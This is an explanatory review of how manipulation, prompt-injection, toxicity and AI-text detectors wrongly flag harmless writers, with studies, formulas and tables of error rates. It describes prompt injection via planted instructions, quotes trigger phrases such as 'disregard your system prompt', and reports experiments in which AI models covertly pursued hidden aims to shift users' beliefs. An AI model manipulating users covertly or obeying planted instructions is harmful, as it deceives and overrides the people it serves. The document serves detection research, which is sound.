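# Who gets flagged when manipulation detectors judge writing style instead of meaning

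## What these detectors measure and how a false flag arises

A manipulation detector is software that labels text as an attempt to influence a person or an AI model by deceptive or coercive means. This is difficult because the same words can serve very different purposes. An unknown adult who writes "don't tell your mum about our chats" to a 13-year-old is asking for secrecy, a known step in grooming a child for abuse. The child's older sibling might send the same message about a surprise present. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) constructed this pair in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* to show that a system that judges only wording must score both messages alike, since only the sender, the recipient and the earlier conversation distinguish them.

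The two messages have the same style but different functions. Style is how a text is written, including its word choice, grammar, predictability, emphasis, formatting and register. Function is what a message does to its reader in context, such as threatening, asking for secrecy or quoting someone else's threat. A detector raises a false flag when it marks a harmless text as manipulative, toxic or an attack, or a human-written text as machine-written. Sabadin and colleagues argue that software should judge function. They looked for public test data built from pairs like this one and found none, in any language, that dealt with grooming, scams or coercion.

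### Four families of detector

Few researchers have measured how often manipulation detectors flag harmless writers. Most available numbers come from prompt-injection detectors, toxicity classifiers and AI-text detectors, which are partly stand-ins for manipulation detectors.

Manipulation is hard to define by wording. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, describe it as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's beliefs, desires or emotions. In open persuasion, the listener knows what the speaker wants and can weigh the case. A detector can't observe hidden aims directly, so its developers look for cues. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines several, including false promises, false urgency and appeals to guilt. Disinformation detectors, which look for false or misleading content spread to cause public harm or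 make a profit, use similar evidence. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ExTax*, rate each text on 17 categories: six persuasion strategies, five emotions (fear, anger, hope, anxiety and sadness) and six narrative roles, such as aggressor or sufferer. A truthful charity appeal could score on several of these categories.

Detectors of this kind respond to language, but their scores poorly predict its effect. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people talk to an AI model, which in some conditions pursued a hidden aim, and measured how far each person's beliefs moved. They then ran the prompts from earlier detection frameworks on the conversations. Only one of the nine resulting scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with the size of the belief change, and that correlation was weak (0.137). The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove the detectors wrong, since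 a failed attempt at manipulation is still manipulation, but they conclude that such tools are "linguistic classifiers" and do not predict behaviour.

Prompt-injection detectors protect AI models against attackers who plant instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, describe a common defence in which a detector in front of the model blocks whatever it classes as malicious and forwards the rest, so a false flag stops a legitimate request from reaching the model. Other detectors pass suspicious text to a slower second check, where each false flag adds delay and expense. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, define an injection by its function, as text that asks the model to do something other than what the user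 requested. Under this definition, a note asking colleagues to bring a laptop to a workshop is not an injection, even though it is an instruction.

Toxicity classifiers score comments for rudeness and abuse. The most widely used, Perspective API, comes from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, which defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service, which closes at the end of 2026. They object that it scores short texts in isolation, so a sentence gets the same score regardless of who sends it or who receives it. Guard models, language models trained to judge whether a message or request is harmful, increasingly do similar work.

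AI-text detectors are meant to tell from a finished text whether a person or a language model wrote it, but "wrote" can refer to the wording or the ideas. In *IdeaLens* (2026), a detector of machine prose flagged 49.3% of texts that combined human ideas with machine wording, while a detector of machine ideas flagged 5.3% of them. Both flagged under 1% of texts with human ideas and human wording. Whether the 49.3% counts as error depends on what the school or publisher forbids.

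Manipulation detectors produce false flags in the same way as these systems. Developers train a classifier on labelled examples and apply a threshold to its scores, and some harmless texts score above it because they resemble the target. The error rates of these systems do not apply to manipulation detectors, and without further evidence we cannot assume that the same people are at risk. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested one such transfer in *MentalManip*. Training language models on seven existing datasets about toxicity and mental health did not make them better at recognising manipulation in film dialogue. Prompt-injection detectors are the most similar to manipulation detectors, because an injection is also an attempt to mislead, though its target is a machine. AI-text detectors are the least similar, because they classify a message by who or what wrote it rather than by its effect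 on the reader.

### How a classifier learns a style cue

A classifier starts from labelled examples. Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 4,000 film dialogues, finding candidates partly by searching scripts for 175 key phrases common in manipulative talk, such as "nobody cares about me", and partly with a preliminary classifier. Three people then judged each dialogue and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.596 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Manipulative dialogues outnumber the others in the finished dataset by more than two to one, although manipulation is rare in ordinary conversation.

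Some feature of the writing will then happen to go with the label. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give a formal definition: an attribute *a*, such as the presence of a word, is spuriously correlated with a label *y* when

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y).

An attribute of a text is a cue for a label if knowing that the text has it changes the chance of that label. For example, in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence contradicts the other, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. This kind of association alone does not separate a bad cue from a good one, since a real threat also raises the chance that a message is harmful. A cue is spurious if a writer could remove it and leave the meaning, and so the correct label, unchanged.

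A classifier may not learn every cue in its training data. To test whether it relies on a particular cue, Ravuru and Srivastava use one language model to rewrite texts without the cue while keeping their meaning, and another to check the rewrites. They then measure whether the classifier's probability for the label falls. Of ten cues in the sentence pairs, the language model BERT relied on nine and the closely related RoBERTa on six. Two detectors trained on the same data may therefore flag different writers.

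Training turns cues into weights. Shire and Kim built one detector simple enough to inspect, a logistic regression on word frequencies. It computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)),

where each x is the prominence of a word in the text, each w is the weight that training gave the word, and b is a constant. A word with weight 5 and prominence 0.3 adds 1.5 to the sum, which multiplies the odds of "attack" by about 4.5. Apart from very common words, the heaviest included "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden", with weights between 4.06 and 5.88. Such trigger words, common in attacks or abuse, raise the score of harmless text too. A request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky scored 0.717. A request for help in writing a system prompt that resists hijacking scored 0.850.

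Harmless prompts can be more likely to be flagged when they contain several trigger words instead of one. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guard models on such prompts. One model, Granite, flagged 1.77% of prompts with a single trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. The samples are small (1.77% is two prompts), and another model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none, so not every model shows the effect.

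A detector flags any text that scores above its threshold. Shire and Kim's simple detector has a threshold of 0.518, so it flags both of the harmless requests. At 0.8, it would still flag the request for help but not the question about the risky phrase. Raising the threshold also tends to let more real attacks through.

### Measuring the errors

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that a detector flags. The detection rate is the share of manipulative texts that it flags. Neither is informative alone, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), two public prompt-injection detectors flagged every harmless excerpt of software documentation in the test, and one also flagged two of five plain sentences such as "The weather is nice today."

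Measuring a false-positive rate requires texts that are certainly harmless. For AI-text detectors, these can be texts from before capable language models were in wide use. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses web pages from before 2022, so every flag must be false. Among 1.77 million English pages, two detectors had 5,278 flags in common, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. Across the web as a whole, the two detectors don't wrongly flag the same pages more often than chance would predict, but an average over so many pages could hide a small group of writers whom both flag.

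No cut-off date guarantees that a message is free of manipulation, so someone has to read it and decide, and readers disagree, as the kappa above reflects. Wang and colleagues read 1,378 dialogues that the language model GPT-4 had flagged as manipulative and judged 914 of them, about two thirds, harmless. That is the share of flags that were wrong. Calculating the false-positive rate would require the number of harmless dialogues that GPT-4 had examined.

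AUC measures how well a detector ranks texts, regardless of the threshold for flagging them. It is the chance that the detector scores a random manipulative text above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, three manipulative and four harmless messages form twelve pairs. If the manipulative message scores higher in nine of them, the AUC is 0.75.

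A detector can reach a high AUC by relying on the wrong cue. Kale and Vishwanath tested linear probes, small classifiers that use an AI model's internal activity to detect injections. On the standard test, a baseline that used only seven numbers about position in the conversation and text length reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to the probes' scores. The training and test data shared the same accidental pattern, so testing on fresh examples could not expose it. The researchers then replaced the attacks with harmless notices in the same formatting. Across six models, the standard probes flagged 92–98% of them. When the researchers added such notices, labeled harmless, to the training data, the figure fell to 3–16% in applications the probes had been trained on.

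A detector's false-positive rate depends on the harmless texts used to measure it as well as on the threshold, so a vendor's "1% false-positive rate" describes the vendor's sample and may not hold for other texts. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, set an AI-text detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts in a reference collection. At that setting, the detector flagged 40% of formal essays by native English-speaking students. At a different threshold, which caught 90% of machine text from familiar sources, it flagged 5.5% of the essays.

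### Perplexity and typicality

Many AI-text detectors react to how predictable a text is. The usual measure is perplexity. A language model goes through the text and assigns a probability to each word as it comes. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a model gives every word of "thank you very much" a probability of 1/2. The product of the four probabilities is 1/16 and the perplexity is 2, as if the model had faced two equally likely options at each step. If the writer ends with "kindly" instead, and the model gives that word a probability of 1/32, the product drops to 1/256 and the perplexity doubles to 4. A text with low perplexity has high typicality, meaning a language model can predict it easily.

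Machine text often has low perplexity, which makes the measure useful, but people write predictable prose too. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the examples of second-language writers who keep to familiar constructions, technical writers who use their field's standard formulations, and careful authors who remove their own oddities. The best test would divide the probability of a text under machine authorship by its probability under human authorship. Smirnov points out that a plain perplexity score approximates the numerator and ignores the denominator. If people and machines are equally likely to write a stock sentence, the ratio is 1, which is no evidence either way, but the sentence's low perplexity still counts against the writer.

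Detectors trained on examples do not compute perplexity, but Smirnov found that they respond to a related quantity, a measure of the text's typicality inside their own networks. When Smirnov matched human and machine texts on this internal measure, one detector's AUC on output from unfamiliar language models fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Matching on perplexity from an outside model lowered it only to 0.83. A perplexity score is therefore a poor predictor of whether a given detector will flag a given essay.

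### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector screens 10,000 messages and catches 90 of the 100 that are manipulative. Of the 9,900 harmless messages, 900 come from a group whose writing style resembles that of manipulative messages.

| Writers | Harmless messages | False-positive rate | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with the suspect style | 900 | 10% | 90 |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
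| All | 9,900 | 1.8% | 180 |

The detector raises 270 flags, and only a third are right. Half of the false flags fall on a group that wrote one eleventh of the harmless messages, so the overall false-flag rate of 1.8% is too low for that group and too high for everyone else. If the group also wrote one eleventh of the manipulative messages, and the detector caught those at the same 90% rate, a flag on one of its members would be right about one time in twelve, compared with nearly half the time for everyone else.

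When the target is rare, most of a detector's flags can be false even if the detector is accurate. In an example by Schnell, an AI-text detector correctly classifies 95% of human essays and 95% of machine essays. If 1% of 10,000 essays are machine-written, it flags 95 of those and 495 human ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct. If half of the essays are machine-written, 95% of its flags are correct. Shire and Kim made the same calculation for their most accurate prompt-injection detector and found that the share of correct flags falls from 89% when one input in ten is an attack to 7% when one in a thousand is.

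Readers can make the same mistake with scores. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a collection that was half toxic. Even if a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of toxicity in that collection, it would mean about 8% in a forum where one comment in a hundred is toxic. The text gives odds of 9 to 1, and multiplying these by the prior odds of 1 to 99 gives 9 to 99. An AI-text detector's "98% AI-generated" may not be a probability. Schnell lists other possibilities, including a rescaled model score or the share of sentences that look machine-written.

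## Three views on using style as evidence

If detectors react to style, schools, publishers and platforms must decide whether to use their scores. Some researchers would use the scores but cap the false-positive rate, some would replace them with judgements of what a message does, and others would not let a score alone support an accusation. The arguments for the first and third positions come from work on AI-text detectors, and the argument for the second comes from work on content moderation and hate-speech detection, but none of this work tested a manipulation detector.

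### Capping the false-positive rate

Sometimes a reader has good reason to care who wrote a text. A teacher sets an essay so that students will practise writing, and shoppers read reviews to learn what other customers thought. Jabarian and Imas (2025) argue in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that experts recognise AI writing well but can't read everything, and that software can check what they can't. Software makes mistakes too, but an institution can measure how often and decide how much error to accept.

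Their proposal is a "policy cap". The institution chooses the highest false-positive rate it will tolerate, α, and adjusts the threshold τ until the detector stays within that limit on a relevant sample of texts. In symbols, it chooses τ to

minimise P(score < τ | machine-written), subject to P(score ≥ τ | human-written) ≤ α.

The first quantity is the share of machine texts that the detector misses. A higher threshold means more misses, so the best choice is the lowest threshold that keeps within the cap. For example, with a cap of 0.5%, the detector may flag at most ten essays in a sample of 2,000 written by humans. If it then misses most machine text, the institution should not use it.

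A cap means the same thing for every detector, whereas a score of 0.7 does not, and the institution can apply a cap without knowing how a detector works. It can also match the cap to the stakes. Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap in education, partly because the detector would then rarely flag students who used AI only to correct their grammar. They expect detectors, language models and evasion tools to keep changing, so they call for routine public audits, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

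There are also reasons to prefer style to other evidence. Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017), in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, point out that news topics change quickly, so a classifier that learns topics soon goes out of date. They presume that writers have little control over their style as a whole, which would make it hard to disguise. Software can also score style immediately, before anyone has checked the facts. Privacy is another advantage, since a style score requires only the text. Sabadin and colleagues, who oppose judging by style, concede that following behaviour across a conversation exposes more ordinary private speech to analysis.

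The claim that style holds steady while topics change is only partly true. Francis (2024), in *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics*, compared 41,172 articles from credible and non-credible publishers. Credible articles were more densely informative in entertainment and health news, by 0.75 and 0.69 standard deviations. This difference almost disappeared in economic news, and in sports and science the two kinds of publisher differed little on most measures. Credible articles depended less on context than non-credible ones in health news, but more in economic news. A detector trained on this cue in health news would therefore count dependence on context against honest economics reporters.

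A cap on the overall rate of false flags also protects writers only on average, since the rate can be much higher among writers with the suspect style. An institution could apply the cap to each group separately, but it would need to know which groups are at risk and have enough harmless texts from each. For example, 200 texts are too few to distinguish a detector that just meets a 0.5% cap from one that errs twice as often, since the first would wrongly flag about one text and the second about two.

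### Judging what a message does

Sabadin and colleagues argue that adjusting the threshold cannot solve the underlying problem. A system that has learned to recognise harm by its wording flags harmless speech that resembles abuse and misses harm in unfamiliar or ordinary words, such as a polite request for secrecy or a friendly offer of money. Raising the threshold reduces the false flags on a dialect but leaves its speakers with less protection from real abuse, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both errors, the system has to become better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones that share their wording or style.

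They consider function a better target because the same harmful acts occur in every language, but in different words. Their main example is grooming. Lorenzo-Dus, Izura and Pérez-Tattam analysed 24 chat logs between convicted groomers and adults posing as children. The groomers built trust, isolated the supposed child, tested compliance and introduced sexual content. Much of the trust-building consisted of praise, small talk and questions about the child's day, which no list of suspicious words would catch.

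Style, on the other hand, varies between communities. A word that is an insult from an outsider can express solidarity within a group, and teasing between friends can look like hostility to a stranger. A detector that treats such wording as evidence of harm therefore penalises some communities for their ordinary speech. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data from these communities is only part of the problem, and that classifiers also learn the wrong associations from their labels. They point out that the best-documented dialect penalty affects African American English, even though English is the language for which developers have the most data.

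Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, share the concern but make a narrower claim. They wrote harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". They also warn that detectors that flag reclaimed slurs penalise the groups that hate speech usually targets. They leave open whether the fault lies in the training data or in the design of the models. If the data is at fault, they suggest adding examples of the kinds a model gets wrong, though this could introduce new biases. Their tests use single messages without any surrounding conversation, so they cannot show whether a detector would distinguish a groomer's request for secrecy from a sibling's.

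Sabadin and colleagues turn their argument into two predictions:

- A system that recognises function should rank harmful messages above their look-alikes about as reliably as an individual native speaker can, in every language it serves.
- Among systems that rank messages well, those that recognise function should vary less from one language to another than those that rely on wording.

Nobody has confirmed either prediction for grooming, scams or coercion, because the necessary test sets do not exist. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that a system must understand a language before it can recognise behaviour in it, so it still needs data. Someone must still decide what counts as isolating or threatening a person, and cultures differ on this. The research on grooming is almost entirely in English, and conversations with adult decoys may differ from those with children. All three researchers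 have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops behavioural detection software, and disclose that they would benefit if others adopted their approach.

### Refusing to accuse on a score alone

Critics of style scores claim that some false flags are unavoidable. They also claim that a score should not be enough to accuse anyone. This second claim could be true even if better engineering could remove every systematic error.

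Smirnov makes the first claim about AI-text detectors that must catch output from new language models. What a detector learns about particular models in training helps little with new ones, but its response to typicality carries over because new models also write predictable text. Careful formal prose by human writers is predictable too, so the signal that helps the detector recognise new models also makes it flag these writers.

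The argument has a simple mathematical core. Suppose that a detector flags a text whenever its typicality *t* is at least θ. Its detection rate and its false-positive rate for a group of writers *i* are

G(θ) = P(t ≥ θ | machine-written) and Fᵢ(θ) = P(t ≥ θ | written by group i).

A developer who wants to catch 90% of machine texts must choose the θ at which G(θ) = 0.9. That choice also fixes Fᵢ(θ) for every group. For example, if 90% of machine texts and 30% of formal essays have a typicality of at least 6, the detector will flag 30% of the essays. Rescaling the scores doesn't change these rates, because the texts keep the same order.

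To avoid this result, the detector needs information other than typicality. Smirnov argues that the other information it learns is tied to the models in its training data, so a detector that relies on it loses the ability to recognise new models. Typicality therefore differs from the usual spurious cue, which developers can try to remove because the detector has something better to rely on.

The conclusion depends on how much typicality drives these detectors' decisions, and Smirnov accepts that it dominates them without fully determining them. The argument also applies to unfamiliar models and unfamiliar collections of human writing, and the problem is milder when the texts resemble the training data. Smirnov identifies one solution, training detectors on formal texts labelled as human, but developers would have to collect such labels for every population they wanted to protect.

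Other researchers warn against relying on detector scores but don't claim that the errors are inevitable. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) advise against using detectors to evaluate people, especially those writing in a second language. They note that these writers might have to use AI to make their English look human. But they regard the bias as a weakness of current methods and recommend alternatives such as watermarking, in which a language model adds a hidden statistical signal to its output.

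Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) say in *Style as a Confound* that a detector's score may reflect how thoroughly someone has polished a text, so institutions should weigh it with other information and not treat it as proof. They also found that some detectors raise very few false flags, which is evidence against the idea that every detector must raise many. Karr, Hua and colleagues (2026) focus on incentives in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, arguing that punishing people on the score alone would put honest users at greater risk than cheats. In their tests of commercial detectors, light AI editing of the kind that guidelines allow was far more likely to trigger a flag than AI text that had gone through software designed to evade detection.

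Someone who opposes accusing students on a score alone can also support a cap on false positives. A school that keeps its false-positive rate to 0.5% will still flag 50 of 10,000 honest essays, and it can't tell from the rate which 50 they are. It could accept this and use the scores only to choose which essays a teacher should look at more closely.

### What style revealed about news

Two older studies of news show what style can and cannot reveal. Potthast and colleagues collected 1,627 articles that nine publishers had shared on Facebook in the weeks before the 2016 US election. Three publishers were mainstream, three were hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) on the left and three were hyperpartisan on the right. Journalists from BuzzFeed checked the articles claim by claim. The researchers trained classifiers on stylistic features, including short sequences of letters, common function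 words, grammatical patterns, readability and the amount of quotation. They always tested on publishers not in the training data, so that a classifier could not succeed by recognising a publisher's house style.

Style separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles fairly well. The classifier caught 89% of the hyperpartisan articles, and 69% of its flags were correct. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two figures, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Left-wing and right-wing hyperpartisan articles also shared some of this style. A style classifier trained without any left-wing articles still recognised 74% of them as hyperpartisan, compared with 68% for one that used topic words. When right-wing articles were left out instead, the figures were 66% and 48%. However, the main classifier had a high false-positive rate, flagging 38% of mainstream articles.

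The same features failed to separate true from false news. The researchers tested this only on hyperpartisan articles, since the mainstream publishers had produced almost no false ones. They counted an article as fake if it was mostly false or a mixture of true and false. Their better style classifier caught 49% of the fake articles and flagged 41% of the true ones. Its F1 score was 0.46, lower than the 0.56 from calling every article fake, and its accuracy was 55%, lower than the 61% from calling every article true.

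The journalists rated 458 of the collection's 801 hyperpartisan articles, or 57%, mostly true, so a correct flag for hyperpartisan style was poor evidence that an article was false. Potthast and colleagues proposed using style only as a first filter to choose articles for closer checking. Their sample covers seven days and nine publishers, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

Several psychological studies suggest that people, at least, may leave traces in their style when they lie. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined how well stylometry, the measurement of writing style, works when honest and dishonest writers use the same language model. They used Grover, a system that can both generate news and detect machine-generated news, and trained its detector separately for each task.

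In one experiment, Grover answered questions about CNN articles. Annotators discarded the nonsensical answers and marked the rest as true or false. The detector had to tell the true answers, which a responsible user would keep, from the false ones a malicious user would keep. In another experiment, the researchers altered *New York Times* articles by adding or deleting "not" or "no", which reversed the meaning of some statements but barely changed the style. For comparison, they tested whether the detector could tell machine text from human text.

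| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human articles and articles with one machine-written sentence added | 95% |
| Human and machine answers to questions about the news | 83% |
| True and false machine answers | 71% |
| Original articles and articles with six altered statements | 65% |
| Original articles and articles with two altered statements | 53% |

The detector could find a single machine-written sentence in an article but performed close to chance when two statements had been reversed. Even its 71% result on true and false answers overstates its ability to detect falsehood, because false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length reached 56%. On short false answers, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%. Access to facts helped much more than attention to style. One volunteer who judged the answers without outside sources had an F1 score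 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71, while another who could look things up scored 0.84.

Schuster and colleagues explain that a language model writes in much the same style whether its user wants a true or a false statement. Their generators are now old, but the explanation depends only on honest and dishonest people using the same model, not on how well it writes. Before the detector was trained on examples of the added machine-written sentences, its accuracy at finding them was only 37%.

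Neither study tested for manipulation, which can rely entirely on true statements, but they show that style can be good evidence of where a text came from without being good evidence of whether it is honest. A cap therefore makes most sense when an institution objects to the source, as a school does when it bans AI-written essays. If the institution objects to deception or coercion, a detector can stay within its cap while measuring where a text came from instead of whether it deceives or coerces.

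### Where the views part

The researchers disagree about who gets flagged and why. Sabadin et al. and Röttger et al. are concerned about dialect speakers and groups that reclaim slurs, while Liang et al. are concerned about people writing in a second language. Smirnov argues that formal prose by native speakers is the hardest to protect. All of them could be right about the systems they studied. A single cap on errors would protect everyone equally if errors fell on writers at random, but if they cluster in certain groups, the error rate needs to be measured for each group.

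Researchers also disagree about whether a detector must make these errors to be robust, meaning able to cope with text unlike its training data. Smirnov thinks AI-text detectors must. Jabarian and Imas found a commercial detector that met a strict cap on false positives and still caught nearly all machine text. This would directly contradict Smirnov's view only if the detector also avoided flagging formal writers while catching text from models absent from its training data. For manipulation detectors, the comparable test is whether they can recognise new tactics without flagging more harmless people who write emphatically.

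It is also uncertain whether judging messages by meaning works better. A language model can follow a conversation and still react to an alarming word in it, so its ability to explain a message does not prove that it judges the message by its function. Researchers can test this by giving the model harmful messages and harmless look-alikes, then counting how many harmful ones it misses and how many harmless ones it flags.

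Finally, people who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about what error rate is acceptable, because the consequences of a false flag depend on how the flag is used. Potthast and colleagues' classifier flagged 38% of mainstream articles. This would waste some of a fact-checker's time if flagged articles were only sent for review, but a platform that deleted them would remove more than a third of mainstream news.

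## Emphatic and commanding language in manipulation and prompt-injection detectors

Manipulation detectors look for emotional and persuasive wording, and prompt-injection detectors look for text that gives orders to an AI model. Harmless sermons, campaign speeches and legal warnings could trigger either, because they try to move people or tell them what to do, often in emphatic language. Researchers have measured the false positives of prompt-injection detectors in some detail. For manipulation detectors, the evidence is mainly their definitions and a few signs of how inaccurate they are.

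### Why honest appeals fit the definitions

Luo and colleagues explicitly describe the categories used by ExTax, their disinformation detector, so anyone can compare them with honest writing. The table pairs some of these categories with hypothetical harmless texts that fit the same descriptions.

| Category | What it covers | A harmless text that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Stress on immediate risks or distressing outcomes | A court's warning that missing a hearing may lead to arrest |
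| Anger | A sense of injustice about a group or institution | A campaign speech about unpaid wages |
| Hope | Promises of breakthroughs or very good outcomes | A sermon on salvation |
| Anxiety | Hidden dangers in everyday practices | A safety notice about carbon monoxide |
| Sadness | The suffering of helpless victims | An appeal for famine relief |
| Justification | Support from an authority or from shared values | A legal brief that cites a precedent |
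| Call | Slogans and claims that the time has come to act | The last line of a campaign speech |
| Manipulative wording | Loaded language, exaggeration or repetition | A litany |

ExTax defines emotional manipulation as language "designed to bypass purely rational processing", which would exclude a preacher who sincerely wants the congregation to think. But the software has only the text, so it has to infer the speaker's intent from the wording.

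It does so in several steps. Four language models read each training text and answer yes or no for every category, with instructions to answer no when in doubt. If *p* is the share of models that answer yes, the training target for that category is

target = p(1 − αH) + 0.5αH,

where H measures their disagreement (0 if they all agree, 1 if they split evenly) and α sets how much disagreement counts. An even split gives a target of 0.5. If all four models see an appeal to fear in a sermon, the target is 1. Averaging therefore softens the mistakes of a single model but leaves any mistake that all four share, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. A smaller network then learns to predict these targets, and a final classifier combines its predictions with other features of the text.

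An emotional text does not automatically get a flag, because the final classifier weighs all 17 categories together. Luo and colleagues trained it to do this using articles and posts about COVID-19, and tested it on those and on political news. In these collections, disinformation showed more anger, fear, simplification and attacks on reputation than real news did. This is the main argument for treating emotional intensity as a sign of deception, and it may well hold for news. The comparison included no sermons, so it does not show that an angry sermon is more likely to deceive than a calm one.

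Religious vocabulary could become a cue in the same way. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, cites Shrestha and Spezzano's finding that fake political news contained more religion-related language. A classifier trained on such news could learn to count that language against a writer, although nobody appears to have checked whether any detector does.

Other definitions are similarly broad. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) describes ten kinds of hidden influence in AI models' replies. They include "authority bias", which covers an authoritative tone and unjustified claims of expertise, and "strategic vagueness", which covers heavy hedging and phrases such as "it depends". A lawyer's writing can resemble either one, depending on how confident it sounds. The paper defines these categories for AI output and ties each one to a manipulative goal,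 but a detector that looks only at tone can't determine whether the expertise is real or the caution warranted.

Shen and colleagues distinguish open persuasion from hidden influence. Under this distinction, most sermons and campaign speeches are persuasion, however emotional they are, because everyone present knows what the speaker wants. But Shen and colleagues also list emotional appeals and social norms among the mechanisms of manipulation, and their taxonomy does not require every feature to be present, so someone applying it loosely could still count an emotional appeal as manipulative.

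### How accurate manipulation detectors are

To build the MentalManip dataset, Wang and colleagues searched for phrases such as "nobody cares about me", which closely resembles "no man cared for my soul" in Psalm 142. Human readers then judged every dialogue, so the resemblance alone would not make a lament a positive example. But because the dataset consists of film dialogue, a classifier can't learn from it that such a line is ordinary in a prayer.

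GPT-4's flags on film dialogue were mostly wrong. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the MentalManip prompt's verdicts barely correlated with how far people's beliefs moved (−0.022). The same was true of a prompt from a project on manipulation in courtroom transcripts (0.039).

A more direct sign of weakness comes from Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They designed a chat interface that warns people when an AI model uses a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or false scarcity, and they first tried to find these tactics with a language model. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies for comparison. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

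κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The two researchers agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa between 0.352 and 0.486. The classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance would predict, with a kappa between 0.010 and 0.106. If the labels were yes or no and everyone said yes half the time, chance agreement would be 50%. A kappa of 0.106 would then mean agreeing on about 55 replies in 100, and a kappa of 0.486 on about 74.

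These figures compare the classifier with human readers, who may have misjudged which tactics the manipulative AI model was using. They also don't show whether the classifier flagged too many replies or too few. Smith and colleagues abandoned the classifier and instead had the model record its tactic before writing each reply, which is possible only in an experiment.

Among the 488 participants in their main study, those who saw warnings moved 3.3 points towards the AI model's hidden aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for the others. Those who saw warnings also rated the AI model as less ethical and less reliable. The warnings came from the AI model's own record of its tactics, so the results don't show how people react to false ones. If false warnings also lower trust, an honest speaker who is flagged would lose credibility with listeners who see the warning.

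Srivastav and colleagues looked for false flags more directly by training simple classifiers to tell apart AI-written replies with and without hidden influence. When the influence appeared in a new context, the classifiers' F1 score fell below 0.15 for several of the ten categories. The classifiers also often flagged harmless replies that shared only vocabulary or style with manipulative ones. This is the clearest evidence that manipulation detectors react to style, but the replies came from AI models answering prompts written for the study, and the human writers at risk of being flagged may use different cues.

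Luo and colleagues tested different versions of their ExTax detector on real and fake news. The basic version caught 60% of the disinformation and falsely flagged 6.9% of the real news, while the complete version caught 81% and flagged 11.8%. An intermediate version caught 75% and flagged only 4.8%, so catching more disinformation did not always mean flagging more real news. These numbers come from a single training run. They chose the complete version, with its higher detection rate, because they wanted the detector to do about equally well on both kinds of news, and they warn that people should check its verdicts before acting on them.

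None of the studies cited here gives a manipulation detector's false-positive rate for sermons, campaign speeches, legal warnings or any other genre of emphatic writing. Luo and colleagues compare social media posts with articles, but they combine false positives and false negatives in one score. The claim that manipulation detectors single out preachers, campaigners or lawyers is plausible but untested.

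### Trigger words in prompt-injection detectors

Researchers have built test sets to provoke false flags from prompt-injection detectors. The best known is NotInject, which Li and Liu (2024) present in *InjecGuard*. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in a collection of attacks than in a collection of ordinary requests. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words with no real link to attacks, which left 113 trigger words, such as "ignore".

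Next, Li and Liu had a language model write 339 harmless sentences, a third of them with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three. They checked by hand that none contained an attack. The sentences cover everyday questions, technical queries and fiction, in several languages. One example they give of a harmless request that detectors misjudge is a question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code.

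The table shows the share of harmless texts each system flagged and the share of attacks it caught. The first four systems are freely available detectors, LakeraGuard is a commercial one, and GPT-4o and LlamaGuard3 are language models. PIGuard is Li and Liu's own detector.

| System | False flags on ordinary requests | False flags on NotInject | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
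| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 65.4% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| PIGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

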